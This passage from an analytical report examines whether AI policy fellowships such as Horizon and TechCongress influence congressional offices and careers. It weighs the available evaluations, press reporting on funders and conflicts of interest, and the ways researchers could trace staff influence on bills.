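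The supervisors spoke warmly of the fellows. One said the fellow "just made us so much faster". Another thought TechCongress fellows were better than some health-policy fellows from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, who tended to want to watch, and a third preferred them to AAAS fellows, who had trouble leaving their research specialty behind. Some of the work was clearly useful. In the first month, one fellow noticed that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. Another commissioned studies from Congress' own research services, which any aide could have done but perhaps would not have thought to do.

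Shorr also gathered evidence on the charge of steering, though he was not looking for it. One fellow described the job as finding out what the member cared about, then working out where technical knowledge could help, which is almost by definition a capacity effect. But senior aides encouraged fellows to bring their own ideas, and one said that the most successful fellows push their offices somewhat. That encouragement left room for a fellow with a strong view about AI to influence the office. Offices could still ignore a fellow's ideas, and at least one had a firm rule against giving fellows politically charged subjects.

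On new posts, Shorr reported two successes among the five former fellows in his sample. Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz each kept a 2017 fellow as permanent staff, which he treated as clear evidence that the programme worked. One supervisor, however, said that politicians chase the news, so Congress will hire people for their technology expertise to the degree that the media cover technology. Press coverage of AI has grown enormously since late 2022. An office that created an AI post in 2024 after hosting a fellow may have been responding to that coverage, and might have created the post without the fellow.

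Shorr was open about the evaluation's limits. He wrote that it did not focus on "judging performance or probing for weakness", and he put suggested corrections in a separate confidential report. Five of the ten fellows had most of their term still to run, so it was too early to know what came of their letters and hearings. He interviewed no office that had turned a fellow down. He promised confidentiality but listed all the interviewees by name and office in an appendix, and with only seven supervisors among them, few would have felt free to be harshly critical. He asked supervisors whether the fellow had changed the office's priorities, the question closest to the dispute over steering, but did not tally the answers. Most of the fellows he interviewed worked on matters such as privacy and cybersecurity, which his interviewees saw as fairly nonpartisan, but AI regulation is more contested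 now than those subjects were in 2018.

Satisfied supervisors are good evidence that fellows were competent and welcome, but poor evidence that policy changed, because an office can value a fellow highly and still do what it would have done anyway. "So much faster" could mean that the same letter went out a week earlier. That sometimes matters, for example when a committee is about to vote on amendments, but nobody can tell whether it did from an interview about the fellowship in general.

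In *Our Impact*, TechCongress makes bolder claims. It credits fellows with helping to organise the Senate hearing at which OpenAI's Sam Altman testified, managing the investigation into the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's allegations, and "driving enactment" of the law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. The hearing claim is modest, and colleagues in the office could confirm it. The claim about the forced-labour act is about cause, and TechCongress doesn't give the details a reader would need to assess it. The act had well-known sponsors in both parties, so a reader would need to know which obstacle the fellow removed and who else was working on it.

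### What Founders Pledge learned about Horizon

Founders Pledge did a much less extensive evaluation than Shorr. It interviewed "several" current and former Horizon fellows and several stakeholders in US policy, but does not say how many people it interviewed, what it asked them or whether any of the stakeholders had supervised a fellow. All the interviewees vouched for Horizon's ability to secure good placements, and all the fellows intended to stay in public service.

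Founders Pledge's finding that every fellow who had finished had stayed in the field deserves some caution. Horizon had placed 50-odd people by then, but its first class had only 15 and fellows can renew their terms, so many must still have been in their placements. The finding could therefore describe a fairly small group, surveyed soon after leaving. Founders Pledge itself thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

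Founders Pledge wanted to know whether Horizon would use more money well, and talking to a few well-placed people is a reasonable way to find out. Those conversations provide almost no evidence about whether fellows changed their host offices' bills or letters, and Founders Pledge did not claim that they had.

### The science fellowships

AAAS has run its fellowships for half a century and has more documentation than the other programmes, though not necessarily better evidence. USAID's *Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report* covers 133 AAAS fellows who worked at the US Agency for International Development between 2018 and 2022. A programme manager held a formal review of about an hour with each fellow every year. The manager spoke first to the fellow's mentor alone, then to both together, then to the fellow alone, so that each could raise complaints in private. Mentors rated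 whether the fellow's scientific input, and separately the policy input, was "evident in office work".

Those two ratings are more relevant than any of the Horizon or TechCongress figures because they concern the office's output, not the fellow's happiness. The feedback was "quite positive", but the mentor who gave the rating also directed the fellow and, to give a poor rating, would have had to tell the programme's manager in person that the year had been wasted. The firm that wrote the report also employed the fellows.

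AAAS tells its alumni that 76 per cent of them "continued to advocate for specific policy" and 88 per cent made lasting professional contacts. It does not say when it asked, how many answered or what counted as advocacy. Scientists who apply for a year in Washington are not a random sample, and "continued" suggests that some were already advocates. An evaluation comparing AAAS fellows with similar people who did not take part is hard to find.

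### Careers and the applicants who nearly got in

A fellowship's effect on careers needs its own estimate, because what fellows do over the next decade might matter more than anything they write in their placement year. A fellow who stays on a committee's staff for eight years, for example, works through four Congresses.

A high retention rate does not measure a fellowship's effect on careers. People who give up a technical job for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and many would have found a way in without it. Suppose that 90 of 100 fellows stay in policy, and that 60 of 100 equally keen people who never held the fellowship also end up there. The programme then accounts for 30 of the 90 policy careers. The best comparison group is near-miss applicants, who reached the last round but did not get a place. Comparing fellows with everyone who applied would overstate the programme's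 effect, because the early rounds remove less able and less committed applicants.

*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) compared fellows with finalists who received no offer or found no placement. It covered four American programmes, none of them about AI: Foster America, Govern For America, the Public Rights Project and the federal government's Presidential Management Fellows. The study used career histories from public professional profiles to follow 2,141 fellows and finalists from 17 classes.

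Fellows and finalists may differ before the programme starts, so the researchers compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 per cent of fellows and 15 per cent of finalists worked in government before applying, and 75 and 40 per cent did so afterwards. Fellows rose by 55 points and finalists by 25, so the estimated effect is 30 points. The method removes any fixed gap between the two groups, but it relies on the assumption that both would have changed by the same amount without the programme.

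In the year after the programme ended, fellows were an estimated 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap narrowed over time but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began. Fellows were no more likely than finalists to be employed, so the programmes seem to have moved people into government who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Yet 57 per cent of the finalists also worked in government at some point over the following years. That figure can't be added to the 30 points to give a retention rate, because it covers several years and the 30 points refer to one. Together, the figures do show that a programme can have a large effect on careers even when many of its fellows would have worked in government anyway.

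This is the best evidence available that fellowships change careers, and it makes a real effect from Horizon or TechCongress more likely than not, but the size of the effect may not carry over. The four programmes placed people in government itself, and some agencies could hire a fellow directly when the term ended. Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that the obstacle the fellowships removed was probably the hiring process, not a lack of motivation. Congressional offices hire quickly and without civil-service procedure, so a fellowship may remove less of an obstacle there, though it still provides introductions that newcomers lack. The assumption behind the method could also fail if agencies chose the finalists who were keenest to stay, since those people might have done better than the others without any fellowship.

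The definition of success also matters. Linos and colleagues counted only federal, state and local government jobs. Finalists who missed out were 12 points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, and 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting and law. Some of those finalists would count as having stayed in policy under Horizon's broader definition, since a researcher at a university policy centre does much the same job as one at a think tank. The effect of a fellowship on working in policy would therefore probably be smaller than 30 points.

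A single programme can do this kind of study on its own applicants. The cancer-prevention fellowship at the US National Cancer Institute interviews about 20 people for each class and takes 10 to 15. Its evaluators compared alumni with interviewees it had not taken, in *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* and again in *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program*. The main difficulty was reaching alumni. Of the 355 eligible in the later study, eight had died and 86 could not be contacted, which left 261 to survey.

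Horizon has an easier task, because its oldest alumni finished only a few years ago and it has the scores of everyone it tested. A single class of 15 would be too small to compare reliably with near-miss applicants. If 90 per cent of fellows and 60 per cent of near-miss applicants worked in policy, the margin of error on the 30-point gap would be about 29 points. With 100 people in each group, it would fall to about 11 points, and Horizon will soon have that many alumni.

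Horizon's other work would complicate the comparison. It has supported more than 1,000 people through events, career advice and headhunting, and it also runs the Career Accelerator. Some of the applicants it rejected for the fellowship have probably received this support. If it helped them, the comparison would understate Horizon's overall effect on careers.

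## What reporters found and how host offices answered

Reporters were the first outsiders to ask the host offices what their fellows did. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. He also described a wider network around the funder that was pressing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared this focus would distract Congress from rules that would bind technology companies sooner.

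Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had chosen Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead with him on AI legislation. All three senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, an influential member of the Judiciary Committee. Lazzaro noted in a summary of the investigation that Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from a job at OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

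The list of host offices cannot show whether the funder wanted to influence AI law or only to send experts where the AI work was heaviest, because both aims would have favoured the same offices.

Four of the hosts' answers to Politico bear on what the fellows did.

| Host | Why the placement drew attention | The host's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Blumenthal | He had just proposed licences for AI developers | Declined to say what part the fellow had played |
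| Senator Heinrich | One of Schumer's three leads on AI | Fellows work under senior aides |
| Senator Young | One of Schumer's three leads on AI | The fellow had only limited involvement in AI |
| Senate Commerce Committee | It handles much AI legislation | The fellow worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act |

The Commerce Committee gave the most specific answer. The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories and authorises research, became law in August 2022, so the fellow was probably helping the committee follow how agencies carried it out. That work is quite different from writing AI rules, although the Act does cover AI research. Young's answer may be true and consistent with Politico's report, which allowed for fellows working on subjects close to AI. Heinrich's answer addressed who was in charge but not what the fellow contributed, because a senior aide who approves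 a fellow's memo may change every line or none. Blumenthal's refusal is not evidence either way, since congressional offices often decline to discuss their staff.

Offices answering a reporter have good reason to play down a fellow's role, because members want credit for their bills and don't want people to think a billionaire's employee wrote them. Programmes recruiting applicants have reason to play it up. Open Philanthropy's promise of work on "drafting legislation" may have been exaggerated, since few of the fellows in Shorr's evaluation had worked on bills.

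The dates limit what some of these fellows could have done. Rounds, Young and Blumenthal hosted nobody from the first class, so their fellows came later, most likely in the summer of 2023, a few months before the story appeared. Blumenthal announced his licensing plan that September, so his fellow may have helped to work out the details. But he did not need a fellow to bring him the idea, because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended licensing to his subcommittee in May.

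Politico's photographs show at least two fellows at the closed AI forum that September. Senators often bring aides to such meetings, and a photograph cannot show whether a fellow wrote the senator's briefing or just took notes. The full investigation established that fellows were in the relevant offices and had the opportunity to influence them. To show that they had an effect, Bordelon would have needed drafts, emails or an account from someone who saw a fellow change a decision.

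Other writers soon made stronger claims from the same facts. Lazzaro wrote that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that they were in these offices to shift policy towards the technology's existential risk, which presented the funder's presumed motive as the fellows' job. Neither had new evidence about what any fellow had done. Lazzaro's word "covertly" also goes too far, because Horizon had announced that its 2023 fellows were starting work in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Outsiders could not easily see who Horizon's donors were or which subjects each fellow handled.

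### Whether the funder's views came with the fellows

The best documentary evidence of steering is still the August 2022 document. In it, Open Philanthropy was open to applicants who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but required no particular worldview. If that interest counted in an applicant's favour, the first class would have leaned towards the funder's concerns before anyone reached an office. But that interest doesn't commit anyone to a policy, since someone can worry about engineered pandemics and still oppose licensing AI developers.

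Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology and that hosts alone direct the work. "We do not take or advance particular policy positions", it told the Washington Examiner in late 2025, adding that both its fellows and its donors span the ideological spectrum. An Open Philanthropy spokesman, Mike Levine, said in 2023 that the funder was separate from Horizon. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, he also said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as "consultants to Open Phil" until they could set up their own organisation. So the people choosing the first class of fellows were working for the funder, though Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently. The separation is easier to accept for later classes, which Horizon selected as an independent nonprofit.

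The claim about donors is hard to check because more than half of the money Horizon received from 2022 to 2024 came through donor-advised funds, which conceal its source. The tax filings that Grantable collected do show $75,000 from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a large general-purpose foundation, but that is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the total. Even if Horizon has many donors of different politics, it may depend on a few who think alike.

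There is better evidence that the fellows disagree among themselves. An anonymous source close to Horizon who had socialised with fellows told the Washington Examiner that their opinions on effective altruism and chip export controls varied widely, and that some were sceptical of both. The Washington Examiner also reported that some fellows had published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing heavy regulation. The essays are stronger evidence than the account of a source friendly to Horizon, because the fellows knew that Horizon and its donors could read them.

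Horizon also has hosts and partners on the right. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has hosted its fellows. In August 2026 Horizon ran a Washington workshop on AI, innovation and security with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. According to a Harvard notice (2026), many attendees of earlier workshops went on to that fellowship or to Horizon's own.

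A funder that chooses its fellows' subjects can influence what their offices work on, even if the fellows are a varied group. Everyone in Horizon's first class worked on AI or biosecurity, the two subjects that most concern donors who fear catastrophes. Even if the fellows' opinions on AI regulation had matched those of Washington as a whole, their offices would have had more staff time for AI and less reason to spend their own staff time on other subjects, such as housing. All subject fellowships have this effect. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's fellows draw attention to health, and few people object, partly because voters already want Congress to work on it.

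Money can also influence fellows through their careers, without anyone giving an order. Many fellows hope to stay in AI policy, where Open Philanthropy's grants have funded many jobs. It gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of that think tank's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). A fellow who hopes to work at such a place may hesitate to tell a senator that catastrophic risk is overrated. Nobody has shown that any fellow held back for this reason, and the fellows who published sceptical essays evidently did not. But the pressure would exist even if Horizon followed all its rules on screening and placement.

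Comparing host offices before, during and after a fellowship could also test whether fellows steer them. If they do, an office's letters and hearing questions should shift towards catastrophic risk when the fellow arrives and shift back when the fellow leaves, unless the office keeps the fellow on. Such a shift would not prove steering, because offices already interested in catastrophic risk seek out fellows, but finding no shift would be strong evidence against it.

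### Long-term risks and present harms

Critics in Politico's reporting feared that congressional offices with fellows would spend more time on the risk that a future AI system escapes control and less on discrimination, privacy or the power of large technology companies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put this concern to Zwetsloot, who replied that some people worried about AI want to prioritise different risks and that Horizon lets fellows and hosts set the agenda.

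Whether work on long-term AI risks displaces work on present harms depends on whether staff time or the senator's time is scarce. A fellow adds staff time, so an office that assigns long-term risks to its fellow can keep its permanent aides on privacy, or even free them from technical questions. But a fellow doesn't give the senator more time at hearings. If the senator has five minutes to question a witness, asking about runaway AI leaves less time for biased hiring software. Attention at hearings can therefore shift even where staff work on present harms continues undiminished.

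The known examples of fellows' work cover present and longer-term concerns, which can lead to the same rules. For example, requiring developers to test their models and report failures would help regulators find both biased and dangerous systems.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to licensing, a policy she believed the funder favoured. She told Politico that it would entrench the few companies able to comply, and that those companies belonged to Open Philanthropy's own network. "It concentrates existing monopolies", she said. Licensing can do this because the cost of compliance is a smaller burden for a large company. But her objection to the policy would apply to the fellows only if they had moved their offices towards licensing, and Politico's account of Blumenthal's office does not establish that.

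### Conflicts of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on policies in which the organisation paying them has an interest. He said AI was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. In Politico's investigation, David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, also objected to the arrangement.

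If Stretton meant that AI companies pay the fellows, the remark describes Horizon poorly, because Horizon takes no corporate money. The companies also lobby Congress themselves. According to Lazzaro, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 26 times the $2.66 million that Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. But much of that lobbying had nothing to do with AI, and lobbyists, unlike fellows, do not work inside senators' offices.

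The main donors had a financial link to the AI industry. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit. Dustin Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner. In 2025, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, he moved his stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity. So for Horizon's first three years, its largest known donor owned part of a company that AI laws would regulate. He can no longer profit personally, but the charity will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

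It is hard to say which laws would have made that stake more valuable. Licensing might have protected Anthropic from smaller rivals, as Raji's argument implies, but strict safety rules might have delayed its products. A fellow on a fixed salary gained nothing either way. The conflict was between the donor's interest and the office's, and it would have mattered only if the donor could act through the fellow.

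Horizon's main protection, its fundraising policy, should stop a donor who offers money for a vote on a particular bill. It does little about a donor who believes that officials who understand AI will come to fear it, because that donor can expect government policy to change without asking for anything. Zwetsloot, a former OpenAI contractor, answered concerns about fellows from AI companies by saying that former employees are sometimes quite critical of such firms.

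Stretton's rule would be clear and easy to enforce, but it would bar most Horizon fellows from the subject they know best. It would also bar scientists on AAAS fellowships from working on research funding, since the association represents scientists. Congress would lose the added staff capacity along with any steering by sponsors. A narrower rule would let fellows work on their subject but require disclosure of their sponsor's large donors, so that colleagues could discount the advice accordingly.

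Funders with other aims also reach congressional staff. The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* offered House and Senate aides a course on six Thursday evenings in June and July 2026. The think tank promised a "market-oriented lens" and off-the-record discussions of the pitfalls of picking winners and losers. Twelve hours of seminars is far less than a year-long placement, but the participants already have the permanent jobs that fellows hope for. R Street also states its viewpoint openly, while Horizon says it has none, leaving outsiders to infer one from its donors.

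### The argument over disclosure

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the conflict-of-interest argument in July 2024. He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the departments of Commerce and Transportation, and announced an investigation in the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. President Biden's executive order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and the White House reported that they had met the deadlines after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suspected that outside organisations had supplied the missing labour through Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignments.

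The numbers don't establish this. In his letter to the science foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz himself listed other ways to find the time, such as pausing projects or adding to existing employees' duties. To support the claim that fellows served their funders' interests, he cited unnamed "critics" and, in a footnote, Politico's investigation. Politico had alleged a risk of influence, but Cruz concluded that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". He gave Moskovitz as an example, although Moskovitz is a donor with an AI investment, not an AI company.

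Cruz had better evidence about secrecy. Agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the Office of Personnel Management. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, told Congress in 2022 that the personnel office "does not know how often the program is being used", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The science foundation alone requested money for 1,630 IPA positions in its 2025 budget, without naming the organisations the people came from. Cruz asked each agency for names, offices, duties and copies of the written agreements. Two months later he asked the RAND Corporation, a think tank that hosts Horizon fellows, to list everyone there who had worked with or for the federal government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

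Axios expected a lengthy investigation if Republicans won the Senate, which they did that November. A published list of names from any such investigation is hard to find. The Washington Examiner's April 2026 report on Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown researcher who had gone to the Biden White House on an IPA assignment, relied on documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Cruz's office did not answer the Examiner's questions. The documents showed that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, which complicated the charge that donors pay for federal officials. Buchanan said that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

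The Washington Examiner cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them, and this applies equally to Horizon's fellows. An official may therefore have agreed with a donor before receiving the money. The donor can still affect policy by making sure that such people are available when a job opens, and this influence would not appear on any disclosure form.

The controversy seems to have produced no new disclosure rule. Senate supervisors' reports still leave out the sponsor's donors. Senators could close that gap by adding a line to the form, but it would be of limited use unless it also covered donors who give through donor-advised funds and offices completed the form.

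### The attacks of 2026

The critics of 2023 feared that effective altruists would let technology companies escape regulation. In 2026, Trump administration officials accused the same movement of trying to regulate AI too heavily. That September, Forlini and Nolan reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" that aimed to force the military into submission, and that his research chief, Emil Michael, had called the ideology "dangerous". Both accounts could be partly right, since a licensing law might burden the whole industry and still favour its largest companies, but neither describes what a particular fellow did.

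In those remarks, the officials attacked the movement, not any fellowship. The reporting came closer to Horizon's donors on 15 September, when *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) linked Moskovitz to what critics called a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism". By November the movement was trying to answer accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

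Agencies had already shown some sensitivity to such associations. In April the Commerce Department dropped its plan for a former Anthropic researcher to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models, and chose Chris Fall, who had served in the first Trump administration. A department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The researcher was not a fellow, and the decision may have had less to do with dislike of effective altruism than with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon at the time over military use of its models.

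Earlier bad publicity did not visibly reduce Horizon's placements. Two years after Politico's investigation, more Republican than Democratic congressional offices had hosted its fellows. Senator Jim Banks was one of the Republican hosts. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped shape his GAIN AI Act, a bill on chip exports. Horizon's 2026 class has 35 fellows, up from an average of about 20 in the previous four classes.

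Republican interest in AI specialists also continued after the September attacks. Irwin reported that in October Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, whom the president had endorsed, advertised for an AI fellow to join his personal staff. By then Moran had introduced a bill to make AI companies report dangerous incidents and co-sponsored another requiring them to be able to shut down their models, without a full-time AI aide on his staff. Because he was recruiting the fellow himself, the advertisement shows that a Republican office wanted AI expertise, but not that it would take someone from Horizon.

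Any effect on Horizon is more likely to appear first in the agencies, which answer to the officials attacking it, than in Congress, where Democrats take control in January 2027. The July 2026 call for Horizon's next class, which Binghamton University reprinted, still offered places in federal agencies. Applications closed on 30 August, about two weeks before the attacks began, so the attacks cannot have deterred that year's applicants. Hosts choose fellows in April and May 2027.

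## How staff influence on a bill can be observed

Reporters could establish which senators had Horizon fellows, but not what any fellow had changed in a bill. To find out, someone would have to trace a bill from the first idea to the final vote and work out who changed its text at each step. Congress publishes the sponsors' names and the wording they introduced, but most of what happens before introduction stays private.

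### Who writes the words

Members of Congress decide what a bill should do but seldom write it. Aides, lobbyists and professional drafters do the writing, according to *The Politics of Legislative Drafting* (Nourse and Schacter, 2002). The study draws on interviews with 18 counsels, the staff lawyers who handle bills. Sixteen worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, which is unusual because almost all its staff are lawyers, and two worked for Legislative Counsel.

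Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, confirmed the point about members with a much larger sample. Over five months in 2011 and 2012 they asked 137 congressional staff the same 171 questions. Most were counsels on 26 committees and in the two chambers' Legislative Counsel offices. The sample was about a fifth of the roughly 650 counsels they thought Congress had. Those who agreed to talk were older than a comparison group and had gone to higher-ranked law schools.

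Neither study covered the aides who work alongside fellows in personal offices. In their second article on the survey, Bressman and Gluck describe personal staff as often young, without law degrees and working towards different goals. The studies are therefore a better guide to how committees write bills than to what a fellow in a senator's office does.

*The Origins of Legislation* (Sitaraman, 2015) identifies eleven ways a first draft comes about, drawing partly on Sitaraman's experience as senior counsel to Senator Elizabeth Warren. In the simplest, a member asks for a bill and an aide outlines it. The aide may send Legislative Counsel a memo and get a draft back, but Nourse and Schacter's interviewees more often wrote a first draft themselves and asked its lawyers for technical corrections. Legislative Counsel checks cross-references and fits the wording to existing statutes, but offices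 don't have to use it.

Next the office sends the draft out for comment, often to the agency that would have to carry out the law. Congressional staff call the agency's help technical assistance. In a survey of agency rule-writers that Sitaraman cites, 78 per cent said their agency always or often gave it. This help can change policy as well as wording. For example, an agency that tells an aide how many inspections it makes, and what each one costs, may persuade the aide to drop a requirement for more.

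The staff whom Gluck and Bressman surveyed estimated, from impression rather than a count of bills, that the White House and agencies wrote 25 per cent of first drafts and that outside groups and policy experts wrote 34 per cent. If these estimates are roughly right, congressional staff of every kind write the first draft of at most two bills in five, and a fellow who works on a bill will often be choosing, checking or correcting text that someone else wrote.

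A committee then takes up the bill and votes on amendments, a stage known as markup. Staff do much of the bargaining beforehand. Committee aides meet with aides from the personal offices of their party's members, circulate successive drafts and change particular words when a member objects. A fellow in a personal office can speak for the member at these meetings and write the member's amendments. According to Bressman and Gluck, the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of a bill's cost also has an enormous effect on its wording, so drafters may change a sentence to lower the estimate.

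Bills that advance usually do so as part of a larger bill. On 23 May 2013, for example, Senator Al Franken introduced a short bill on accelerated learning. Within two weeks, Democrats on the Senate education committee introduced a rewrite of the main federal schools law that included his bill almost word for word.

### What each stage leaves behind

A fellow could leave evidence at every stage, but outsiders can see little of it.

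| Stage | What a fellow might leave | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Request and outline | Memos to the member, calendar entries, emails | The office |
| Legislative Counsel's draft | Successive versions, comments in the margin, emails to the lawyers | The office and Legislative Counsel |
| Outside comment | Drafts and covering emails | The office and whoever received them |
| Markup | Amendments under the member's name, emails about wording | Amendments are public, emails are not |
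| Merging into a larger bill | Matching wording, emails between committees and party leaders | The wording is public, emails are not |
| Afterwards | Staff lists in some committee reports, the fellow's own account | Anyone |

The Freedom of Information Act applies to executive agencies and not to Congress, so a reporter cannot use it to demand a senator's drafts or emails. The Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel promises senators and staff that their communications with it are always confidential, a protection Sitaraman compares to attorney-client privilege. Committees send their old files to the National Archives, where Senate files normally stay closed for 20 years and House files for 30. Senate committee drafts from 2023 will therefore normally stay closed until the 2040s. Members own their office papers and may destroy them.

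Payroll records do not help much either, since they omit fellows unless an office later hires them. Supervisors' reports are more useful for dating a Senate placement, because Senate rules require one when the fellow starts, one at the end of each quarter and one when the fellow leaves. Offices file these reports with the Senate's Office of Public Records (Senate Select Committee on Ethics, 2021). The House has no similar rule, as the Project On Government Oversight noted in *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, so researchers have to date House placements from programme announcements or fellows' CVs.

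The best way around Congress's secrecy is to request its correspondence from the people who receive it. If a fellow sends a draft to the Commerce Department, the department's copy can be requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies have tried to keep such exchanges confidential, but in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by the watchdog American Oversight, that they could not withhold emails with congressional aides by treating them as internal documents. Companies and advocacy groups also hold copies, but nobody can compel them to publish.

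Committees occasionally do part of their drafting in public. After contaminated drugs from a Massachusetts pharmacy killed 32 people in 2012, staff from both parties on the Senate education and health committee wrote a bill to regulate such pharmacies. They posted a draft online on 26 April 2013, invited comments and revised the bill for senators to introduce on 15 May. Anyone can compare the two versions, but the comparison does not show which aides made the changes.

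Staff are hard to survey directly. LegBranch's *Congressional Capacity Survey* was sent to 8,485 congressional staff in 2017, and 441 replied, about 5 per cent. Gluck and Bressman attribute staff's reluctance to busy schedules and fear of leaks.

Fellows are freer to talk once they leave, but what they publish tends to be vague about their influence on bills. In *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy*, Genasci Smith describes a summer handling AI and cybersecurity for Senator John Hickenlooper. Genasci Smith wrote memos on export controls, gave the senator three-minute briefings and helped with renewing a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, consulting a Stanford professor who had helped to draft the original law. The account does not identify any bill text that Genasci Smith wrote or changed. A researcher could still use it as a lead, because it identifies a law,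 an office and a professor who might remember the conversation.

### Comparing the wording

Researchers without access to emails can look for influence by comparing a bill with earlier proposals to find borrowed wording. Software lines up two texts, adds points for each matching word, subtracts points for each word changed, added or dropped, and picks out the stretch with the highest score.

In an invented example, a think tank proposes that "developers shall report any serious safety incident to the Secretary within 72 hours", and a later bill requires that "developers shall report each serious safety incident to the Secretary within 15 days". If each matching word adds two points and each changed word subtracts one, the highest-scoring stretch runs from "developers" to "within". It has ten matching words and one changed word, for a score of 19. Including the last two words would lower the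 score to 17.

A score of 19 means little by itself, because phrases like "shall report to the Secretary within" appear throughout federal law. The researcher would need to score the same bill against hundreds of unrelated texts to see how high scores get by chance, and would give rare phrases more weight than common ones.

Comparing a bill with earlier text can work well when somebody has that text. In 2013 The New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill on derivatives. The newspaper knew where the words came from because it had seen emails as well as the bill. Such cases seldom become public because, as Sitaraman points out, members don't like to admit that an interest group wrote their legislation.

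Without the emails, two texts may match because both took their words from a third. Drafters reuse language on purpose, because a new measure has to fit existing law. Most proposals deal with matters that Congress has legislated on before, according to the Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Responsibilities of the Legislative Drafter*. AI bills are especially likely to share language. Congress defined artificial intelligence in a 2020 law as a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, in words close to those that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had adopted the year before. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the 2020 definition, and so have many bills since. The order also required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a number later used in think-tank papers and state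 bills. If a fellow's office and a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy both used that number, both most likely took it from the order.

A wrong section number or an odd term that nobody else uses, repeated from a proposal in a bill, is better evidence of influence than a repeated sensible idea, because the two texts are much less likely to have a common source. Dates also help, but less than one might expect, because an office may send its draft to a think tank for comment and the think tank may then publish the same language as its own.

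The method can also miss influence, because Legislative Counsel may rewrite a fellow's idea so thoroughly that no phrase survives. Even a perfect match shows only that two documents share text. Software would find Franken's bill inside the schools bill at once, but it could not identify the aide who wrote it or the one who persuaded the committee to include it.

### Comparing offices over time

A researcher could instead count the AI bills, hearing questions and letters an office produced before, during and after a placement. Bills and most hearing questions are public, and offices usually publish the letters they are proud of. The researcher could then compare the changes with those in similar offices without fellows, using the difference-in-differences method that Linos and colleagues applied to careers. The figures below are invented and show AI letters per office per year.

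| | Year before | Year with the fellow | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with a fellow | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Similar offices without one | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Offices with a fellow sent six more letters than the year before. Offices without one sent four more, as interest in AI rose throughout Congress after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The fellow's apparent effect is the difference, two letters. The same calculation for the year after the placement gives minus one, so any effect did not last.

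The method assumes that without a fellow, the number of letters would have risen by the same amount in both groups, but growing interest may multiply the number instead. The offices without a fellow sent five times as many letters as before. At that rate, the offices with a fellow would have gone from two letters to ten without any help, but they sent eight, so the fellow would appear to have reduced the number of letters by two. More years of data from before the placement would help to decide between the two assumptions, but few offices wrote about AI often enough before 2022 to show a trend.

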